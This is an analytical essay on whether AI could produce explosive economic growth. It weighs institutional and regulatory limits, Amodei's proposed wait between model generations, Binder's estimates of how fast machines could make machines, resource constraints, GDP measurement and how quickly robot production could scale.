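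According to Westphal's *Industrial Policy in an Export-Propelled Economy* (1990), South Korea used the same tools as other poor countries, such as taxes and subsidies, credit rationing, licences and public enterprises, but within a radically different strategy. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* describes a common view that such policies did poorly in Latin America and Africa, often because firms and officials used them to enrich themselves. Rodrik thinks South Korea and Taiwan avoided this partly because income and wealth were fairly equal. He thinks intervention also worked because their workers were well educated for such poor countries.

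The claim that bad institutions prevent spurts is therefore reasonably well supported, although the evidence comes from a few countries that differed in many ways. The claim that good institutions hold growth to about 10 per cent a year has much less support. If the need for consent had set that limit, countries whose governments could ignore their people should have grown much faster than the rest. China's government could override most opposition, and South Korea launched its heavy-industry programme only after President Park Chung-hee had seized autocratic powers in late 1972. Yet Japan in the 1960s, with free elections and independent unions, grew about as fast as China did later.

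Consent might not come as easily at 30 per cent growth. In all three countries, most people who changed jobs moved to better-paid ones, but people who lost their jobs to machines might not find better work.

### Paperwork, permits and trust

AI could do much of the work inside institutions, such as drafting permit applications, checking engineering designs and forecasting electricity demand. A planning office with plenty of AI might notice the missing foundry in the example above sooner than South Korea's officials could. But once a government subsidised the foundry, its owners would lobby to keep the subsidy, and AI would help them do it. Similarly, if AI lets a developer draft an application in an hour, neighbours can draft an objection just as quickly, so disputes might become more common.

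Data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, need large amounts of electricity and run into both kinds of delay. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier, compared with under two years for those completed in 2008. AI could speed up the engineering studies behind each connection, but it would be less help in settling who should pay for new power lines.

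Data Center Watch, a research project on local opposition, estimated that such opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The total overstates the loss, because it includes the full value of projects that were only delayed, and developers can often find a more willing town. But better paperwork will not win over residents who object to noise or higher electricity bills.

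Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's impact to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's capabilities improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Self-driving cars meet resistance even though, according to the paper, they are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and his colleagues don't regard these delays as permanent. They want regulators to ask how drug testing could become faster, and they criticise people who defend existing procedures for their own sake. So the limit they describe is one that societies can raise, though perhaps not quickly.

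*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Damon Binder expects shorter delays in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also thinks that AI able to do any human job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new machine, since an employer could hand it a task.

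The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of AI. A company has to reorganise much more to use AI that does half a job than to use AI that does the whole job. Even with the second kind, a hospital would need to know who pays when the AI harms a patient. Erdil and Besiroglu note that laws could also bar AI from working in hospitals and courtrooms without human supervision, which would prevent full automation there however capable AI became.

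### Paying the people who lose

China's dual-track reform suggests that governments can win consent for disruptive change by protecting the people who would otherwise lose from it. Fast growth would make this protection easier to afford. Suppose AI took over the jobs of a tenth of all workers in a year when output grew by 30 per cent. If wages are two thirds of income, replacing those workers' pay would cost about 7 per cent of the previous year's output, or less than a quarter of the increase.

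But the gains would go mainly to the owners of the machines, and a government would have to tax those owners to pay the compensation. Binder worries that governments would have less reason to do this. They have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which he thinks has helped keep rulers accountable. A state that got its income and military strength from machines could ignore its people, as some rulers with oil wealth do now. The political limit on growth might then disappear because the state no longer needed its people's consent.

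### Whether rivalry defeats restraint

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the spread of AI but thinks regulation is very unlikely to stop it. If one American state banned robots, factories would move to another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even a pact between the two countries would fail unless they could also keep the rest of the world from building or importing the technology.

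The faster growth could be, the further a delay would leave a country behind its rivals. If a country's economy does not grow for two years while an equal-sized rival grows by 2 per cent a year, the rival ends up 4 per cent larger. If the rival grows by 10 per cent a year, it ends up 21 per cent larger, and if it doubles every year, four times as large. That makes a permanent ban hard to sustain. The case against a short delay is weaker, because six weeks without growth would leave a country only about 8 per cent behind even a rival that doubled every year.

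Erdil and Besiroglu give regulation a 10 to 33 per cent chance of blocking explosive growth, which they call "unlikely". Their summary, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, still counts regulation among the strongest arguments against expecting such growth. Governments could restrict the largest training runs fairly easily at first, because these need so many computers. But as chips and algorithms improve, the same AI needs less computing power. The human brain shows that intelligence can run on very little energy, so enforcement might eventually require surveillance on a scale no country has attempted.

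Erdil and Besiroglu cite England as a precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers got around the bans and the government eventually repealed them. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from rivals, but it is less useful as a guide to whether a country would restrain its own industry, which England never tried to do. Erdil and Besiroglu also compare AI to nuclear weapons, where agreements have been imperfect and have not stopped proliferation.

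Their estimate is about whether regulation would prevent explosive growth altogether. One year of 30 per cent growth before 2100 would count as explosive growth by their definition, so regulation that delayed it by twenty years would not count as blocking it. In the first decade after AI became able to do most work, regulation could matter far more than their estimate suggests. They also raise the possibility that early AI systems will be so unsafe that companies lose money by using them. Companies would then hold back out of self-interest, even without a treaty.

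American policy on AI so far falls between no regulation and a ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. But despite rivalry with China, the federal government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, days after its release.

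### A wait between model generations

The most specific proposal for restraint comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic and wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

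A compulsory wait is a strict ceiling on growth because it limits the number of model generations in a year, however clever the models become. The table assumes that all progress stops during the wait, but people and older models could keep working, so the real effect would be smaller.

| Time to build each generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
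|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 14-day wait would hardly matter at a pace of two generations of models a year, but it would matter much more if AI cut the time to build a model to a month. Amodei wants to prevent that kind of acceleration. The Straits Times reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

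Critics object from both sides. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that compulsory testing would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström thinks Anthropic's wait is far too short. If, as he supposes, six more generations of models came between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously capable AI, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

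Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition hasn't ruled out restraint, but it seems to have limited it to weeks. Even a long wait between generations would not stop companies from building more data centres and robots to run the models they already had.

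## Growth if machines can do all the work

South Korea's factories had diminishing returns because the number of machines grew faster than the number of people who could run them. Under full automation, a firm could also build machines to do the workers' jobs, so each new machine would add as much output as the last. Premise 3, the claim that the old limits will still hold when AI does much of the work, is weakest in this case.

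In growth accounting, full automation means capital's share of income rises to one. The table reworks the earlier example of a country with a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and 5 per cent depreciation. The last column leaves out the 4 percentage points a year that workers and TFP added to growth in that example.

| Investment share | People do the work: growth at first | People do the work: growth in the long run | Machines do all the work: growth every year |
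|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 11% |
| 60% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 19% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 35% |

Growth no longer fades, so an economy that invested 60 per cent of its output would keep doubling every four years. But the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts American private investment at about 18 per cent of output, and at that share the formula gives growth of only 2.2 per cent a year. People would have good reason to save more, since capital in this example earns 35 per cent a year after depreciation.

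The Foundation for American Innovation's essay objects that if a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by even slightly less than 1 per cent, diminishing returns will eventually slow this kind of growth. That is true, but the slowdown can take a long time. Suppose people reinvest everything. If the increase in output is 0.95 per cent, growth starts at 33 per cent a year and is still 25 per cent after capital has grown a hundredfold. If it is 0.8 per cent, growth falls from 28 to 16 per cent after only a tenfold increase in capital. How quickly growth slows therefore depends a good deal on how much production still relies on things that machines can't make, such as land and ore.

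### Counting only the machines that make machines

Damon Binder calculates the capital reproduction rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy's machines could make more machines. He leaves out houses, shops and hospitals, which are part of a typical economy's capital but don't help to build machines. This omission is the main reason he gets growth faster than 35 per cent.

A two-industry economy shows how the method works. Suppose it has 100 machines, and a tenth of its machines wear out each year. Each machine in a machine factory builds one new machine a year from two tonnes of steel, and each machine in a steel mill makes three tonnes of steel a year. If 60 machines are in the factories and 40 in the mills, the mills make 120 tonnes, exactly enough for the factories to build 60 machines. Ten machines wear out, so the economy ends the year with 150, an increase of 50 per cent.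 It can grow this fast every year if it keeps the same 60:40 split.

Any other split gives slower growth. For example, with 80 machines in the works and 20 in the mills, there would be steel for only 30 new machines, and growth would be 20 per cent. The next table shows the best split when the assumptions are changed one at a time.

| Assumption | Machines in works | Machines in mills | New machines | Growth |
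|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Each machine needs a robot operator that costs a tenth as much as the machine | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45% |
| Poorer ore halves the steel each mill machine makes | 43 | 57 | 43 | 33% |
| Hotels use 40 of the machines | 36 | 24 | 36 | 26% |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 398 American industries. The data come from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, and from figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. On the fastest path, this must hold for every industry at once:

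output = materials that other industries use up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

Binder finds the highest growth rate that satisfies all 398 equations, and the mix of industries that goes with it. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. An economy like today's would need years to shift towards that mix, so this growth rate applies after the shift.

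### How fast the machines could multiply

The next table gives Binder's results as continuous rates, and the brackets show doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. In the first column of results, plants run for as many hours as they do now. In the second they run day and night but stop for maintenance, and in the third they never stop.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Current hours | Day and night | No stops |
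|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.6) |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
| People also consume | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

Rates of 0.61, 0.45 and 0.23 correspond to annual growth of 84, 57 and 26 per cent. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the second and third columns, because robots don't need to go home. With consumption included, those two columns give 38 and 77 per cent a year. Even his slowest case is more than twice the growth rate of any large economy in its best decade, but it is just below 30 per cent, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

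The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect on growth. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. But the new steelworks and power stations it helps to run take far longer to pay back, and they determine how fast the economy can grow.

Delays matter more, because at these growth rates materials stuck in a half-built factory for two years could otherwise have more than doubled. The table assumes that structures wait six months on average before they become useful, and equipment one month. Most factories take one to two years to build, but builders use the materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. Six months is close to good current practice. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

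Consumption has the largest effect, and it depends on people's choices more than on engineering. Binder uses a standard formula for how much people would save if they weighed present against future consumption:

growth = (fastest possible growth − discount rate) ÷ elasticity

The discount rate measures impatience, and the elasticity measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. His results fit a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of about 1.5, which gives (0.45 − 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.23. People would then reinvest about half of what was left after replacing worn-out capital. That is more than Singapore invested in 1984, because its figure of 47 per cent of output includes replacements.

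Binder thinks that competition could push saving higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be twice as large as the second within two years. Governments that fear their neighbours might favour more reinvestment for that reason, but voters who had just lost their jobs to machines might prefer to consume more of the gains.

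### Two cruder estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches a similar figure in two simpler ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. If all that value took the form of new factories, manufacturing capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

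The calculation ignores that new factories would start producing before the two years were up, which would shorten the doubling time to about a year and a half. It also leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which would lengthen it. Binder's tables account for both.

The second estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation, with a return of 200 per cent a year, and points out that outside investment could increase the number of robots faster than their own earnings would allow.

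But a payback time is a poor guide to how fast a whole economy can double. The $240,000 reflects what employers pay while workers are scarce, and it would fall as robots became plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar also recognise that new robot factories would have to be built, and that building them in weeks would be very expensive. They lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the first. At one point they describe the likely doubling time as "a few years", so their range is wide.

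The agreement with Binder is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and both estimates use the same government statistics. Binder's calculation deserves most of the weight because it traces each material back through the industries that make it.

### Ore, oil and electricity

More expensive metal would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1 per cent of output. Copper is probably the tightest constraint among the metals industry uses in bulk. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Binder estimates that an economy twice today's size would have to mine ore with 0.37 per cent copper, which would take about 40 per cent more capital per tonne of copper than today. An economy ten times today's size would have to use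 ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much capital as it does now.

When the copper content of ore falls to around 0.1 per cent, the copper no longer forms separate grains that miners can extract from the rock, and getting it out takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring long before then, and iron and aluminium ores are abundant. Binder estimates that scarcer metals would together lower the yearly growth rate by about 0.02.

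Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times today's size would require at least 2,500 billion, which is more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

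An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow much more slowly. With plants running day and night, and before accounting for delays, Binder's rate is 0.79 with today's fuels. It falls to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030.

His main results seem too high. He allows for depletion by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, and says this also covers the switch to renewable power, but it lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. A rough calculation using his solar figure instead gives 0.40 after construction delays and 0.20 once people also consume, or about 22 per cent a year. The true figure could be lower, because four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running through the night. Cheaper panels and batteries would raise it.

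### Machines as capable as people

Everything so far assumes AI that can do any job and robots that can carry out its instructions. Binder says current systems are not close to this. He expects the robots to follow once the AI exists, because the hardware is already good but has lacked a mind to guide it. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s.

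If the machines turned out to be clumsy, growth would be slower but still fast. If robots cost ten times as much and each job took ten times as much computing, the growth rate at current hours would fall from 0.56 to 0.33, which is still a doubling in about two years. Tasks that machines can't do at all are a different problem, because adding more robots wouldn't help.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, examine how an economy might reach full automation. In their model, machines need data to learn each task, and the data come from doing the task. With a fixed stock of capital, automation eventually becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so if it were 10 per cent after ten years, it might be 5 per cent after 20 and 2.5 per cent after 40. People would still do the remaining tasks because they would be cheaper than machines, even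 though machines could do them.

Growth becomes explosive once people in the model can save and build more machines. More capital means more production, which yields more data, and data don't wear out. Growth explodes even if data have steeply diminishing returns and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. So growth can take off without full automation arriving all at once. But the model's most doubtful assumption is that enough data will make machines better at every task without limit.

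### Chips and the cost of computing

Growth could be much slower if human-level AI needed far more computing power than Binder assumes. He relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the computation needed to match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips could do the work of more than a hundred people, and about five cents' worth of data centre would replace a dollar of yearly wages.

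But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If the true requirement were 100 times Binder's figure, it would take $5 worth of data centre to replace each dollar of yearly wages. If the equipment lasted five years, replacing it would cost as much per year as the wages, and firms would have little reason to automate. In a reply to readers under the name djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth strongly. He doesn't expect the slowdown to last long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

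Chip factories are also slow to build and depend on rare, intricate equipment. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long waits by starting more factories early. In his fastest-growing mix, all electronics come to 6.4 per cent of output and data centres to 0.5 per cent. His reply is a good one for an economy that has already been growing fast for years, but it is less convincing for the first few years, when everyone would want chips from the few existing factories. He says he hasn't studied this in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide a shortage.

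### Other methods and other countries

Binder's main calculation holds production methods fixed, which makes the result too low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets firms choose different methods, though not invent new ones. A plant without people needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department. If plants run day and night and construction is as quick as the best existing examples, leaving these out raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Firms would also build cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since it makes little sense to build machines to last 30 years in an economy that doubles every year.

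An economy where machines do all the work might even go back to old methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be worthwhile if workers cost almost nothing. With free labour, the reproduction rate was more than twice as high using the American methods of 1947 as it is with recent ones. Much of the progress that has made workers richer since then has also raised the capital needed per unit of output, and so lowered this ceiling.

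Combining these changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year before consumption, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is confident about removing the offices but much less sure about the other changes, because few of the old and new industries make goods similar enough to compare, and nobody knows how lightly a power station can safely be built.

New technology could raise the rate further. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before improvements in robot technology doubled their growth rate. They also note that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This suggests that very fast reproduction is physically possible, but robots would need infrastructure that animals don't, such as a power grid, and it would have to be built too.

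Delays in putting new machines to work would increasingly limit growth in such an economy. If every new machine took half a year to start work, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year would grow at 0.70. Making its machines ten times as productive would raise the rate only to 2.65. Past a certain point, shortening the delay would increase growth more than improving the machines.

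Binder also assumes a closed economy, which is right for the world as a whole but makes the result too low for a single country, which could buy machines abroad as South Korea did. The choice of the United States doesn't seem to matter much. In a coarser version of the calculation, the rate with free labour is 0.54 for the United States. It ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France across 16 rich countries, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

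### Fast machines and slow GDP

The records in premise 1 are for GDP, whereas Binder's rates are for physical output. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that the two could diverge completely. Real GDP growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by how much people spend on it. If people lose interest in a good as it becomes abundant, they spend a smaller share of their money on it, and its growth counts for less.

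Suppose people spend a tenth of their money on factory goods, whose output doubles every year, and the rest on services, whose output grows by 2 per cent. Consumption then grows by 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 per cent. If the share spent on factory goods falls to a fiftieth, growth drops to about 4 per cent, even though factory output still doubles every year.

This resembles the familiar argument that slow-growing services hold the economy back, but Trammell adds that new goods could have the same effect even when machines produce everything. In one of his examples, the supply of food grows by 5 per cent a year until somebody invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by only 1 per cent a year. People are better off, since they have music as well as all the food they would have had. But as they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, growth falls towards 1 per cent. An AI boom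 that kept producing desirable new things could keep lowering growth in this way.

Binder does not convert his results into GDP. He argues that an industrial explosion would upend the prices that any conversion relies on, and that physical output is a better guide to military power, jobs and material abundance. His argument is reasonable if the question is how much the world would change. But if premise 4, that AI-driven growth in rich economies will not go much higher, refers to GDP growth, his argument doesn't settle it.

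Still, Trammell's mechanism would probably matter little early in a boom, because GDP includes investment as well as consumption. If half of all spending went on new machines and buildings, and the quantity bought grew by 50 per cent a year, that alone would add 25 percentage points to GDP growth. The mechanism would matter more later, when people wanted fewer new factories and more of whatever was still scarce.

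Trammell calls the basic argument for explosive GDP growth powerful: if robots can make everything, including robots, growth equals the share of output reinvested multiplied by the number of robots each robot can build in a year. But he gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold GDP back before its growth rate has risen tenfold. Allowing for new goods and other surprises, he gives about a one-in-two chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. His median forecast for peak growth is therefore close to the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth.

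## How long the first doubling would take

An economy that could eventually double every year would need several years to reach that pace. To match the mix of industries that grows fastest in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American machinery makers would have to grow about sixteenfold, even if the rest of the economy stood still. Doing so would take two years if their output doubled every six months. Metal producers would have to grow elevenfold and would need new furnaces and rolling mills from the same machinery makers.

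Total output also grows slowly at first because investment is a small part of it. Binder notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. If consumption stays at today's level, investment must rise sixfold, from one fifth of today's output to six fifths, for total output to double.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

Binder's simplest version of the problem has two parts, the existing economy and a new sector in which machines do all the work. Investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into the new sector each year, and the new sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy:

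years to double = ln(1 + rate × capital-output ratio ÷ share invested) ÷ rate

Suppose the capital reproduction rate is 0.6 a year and the capital-output ratio is 3. If investors put 13 per cent of output into the new sector, roughly what the United States spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the doubling take less than three times as long, because most of the new sector's growth comes from its own output.

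The average growth rate over those 4.5 years hides a steep acceleration:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output | 6% | 10% | 17% | 26% | 38% |

For the first two years, growth would be no faster than East Asia has already achieved. The 13 per cent figure is generous, since much of that spending replaces worn-out capital in the existing economy. If investors could spare only 5 per cent, the first doubling would take six years.

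### Seventy-one industries growing at different speeds

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries. Each can produce only as much as its existing plant allows, and an imaginary planner decides which industries to expand. The planner must keep supplying everything people consume today. Foreign trade stays at its present level, so the country has to build all the extra machinery itself.

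The planner's ultimate goal makes little difference. Over a long enough period, even the quickest way to get more shoes is to expand machinery and metals first and build shoe factories at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because drivers on a long journey save time by going out of their way to use a fast road.

Since industries double at different times, Binder measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. Everything else needs energy, and utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand because they are already large and power stations and grids take a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months.

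The table shows how long each doubling of energy output takes in the model, with the equivalent annual growth rate in brackets. These times leave out construction delays.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant runs for current hours | 4.3 years (17%) | 1.9 years (44%) | 1.5 years (59%) |
| Plant runs day and night | 2.4 years (33%) | 1.4 years (64%) | 1.1 years (88%) |

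Longer hours shorten the first doubling so much because they raise output before anyone has built anything new. The price of robots and computing matters as little here as it does for the long-run rate. If machine labour were free, the first doubling at current hours would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3.

Reusing materials from the existing economy wouldn't help much either, because people are still using most of its buildings. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in houses, shops, offices and hospitals. Even if builders could reuse an unrealistically large share of the materials, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

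### Construction delays and saving

New plant also takes time to build, and people may want to save less than the planner would like. The next table gives the years to the first doubling with plant running day and night. The delay is again the average wait before new capital becomes useful, which is about half the construction time.

| Most that people will invest | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
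|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The most plausible combinations give a first doubling in roughly four to five years, or growth of 15 to 19 per cent a year. With a half-year delay and investment of up to 50 per cent of output, the economy doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Growth over the 6.6 years averages 23 per cent a year, more than twice the ten-year record in premise 1.

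Investing more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster. In the first few years, a shortage of machine makers and power stations limits growth more than a shortage of saving does.

Binder's model probably makes the early years look too easy. It leaves out the rising cost of oil and the switch to cleaner power. It also starts with robots and AI that already work well in every industry, and its planner never makes mistakes like the one in 1941 that left American shipyards with plenty of steel in the wrong sizes. On the other hand, firms would probably have begun to automate and build up these industries before AI could do every job, which would shorten the time to the first doubling.

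Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories during the boom. People would therefore do much of the work in the first doubling, even though machines could in principle do all of it.

The first doubling would require growth of 15 to 19 per cent a year, close to what the United States achieved in 1941–43, when real GDP grew by nearly 18 per cent a year. The two measures differ, since Binder counts energy output and the wartime figures count weapons at doubtful prices. The war economy also started with idle workers and plant, and its three years of growth raised output by 64 per cent, well short of a doubling. No large economy has sustained the pace of the second doubling.

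### How quickly factories could make robots

Binder's model has more than 20 million robots at work after about four years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines whether industry could build them that fast. It looks at what happened to production when a war suddenly raised demand. In the table, a multiplier of 1.25 means output grew by 25 per cent a year, and the last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

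| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
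| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge in demand speeds up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. World output of drones of all kinds has recently doubled every 33 months, which means it has multiplied by about 1.29 a year. An acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise that annual multiplier to between 1.8 and 2.8.

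The range would be wider if it included the smallest and largest accelerations in the table, and six cases are weak evidence of what is typical. The figures are also for single products, so they are little guide to how fast a whole economy could expand.

Output can't rise far above its present trend until new factories open. In China a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 is possible if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though American car makers can refit an existing plant in 6 to 10 months. Tesla's Shanghai factory was built quickly, but trial production of cars still began eight months after work started, because machinery must be installed and tested before a finished building can be used. Binder's half-year delay looks optimistic at Western building speeds.

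Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. About seven billion cameras, for instance, are sold each year. Precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, are in the shortest supply. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study needs six, so current supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Hands with many more joints could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times in a demand surge.

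Their estimates for the end of 2030 assume that demand surges at the end of 2027:

| Robots made per year | 2025 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

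Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them. If those ten million robots worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 44 million people working full time. So building robots needn't delay the first doubling for long. Supplies of electricity and metals would probably take longer to expand, as they do in Binder's model.

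Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Their figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the first few years, but if robots prove able to do factory work, the figures are too low for later years. Even the first few years would be a sharp break with the past, because the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought.

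### The data-centre boom as a test

Companies are already spending on AI fast enough to strain their suppliers, so the data-centre boom is an early test of how quickly an economy can shift towards new capital goods. The table shows investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
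|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

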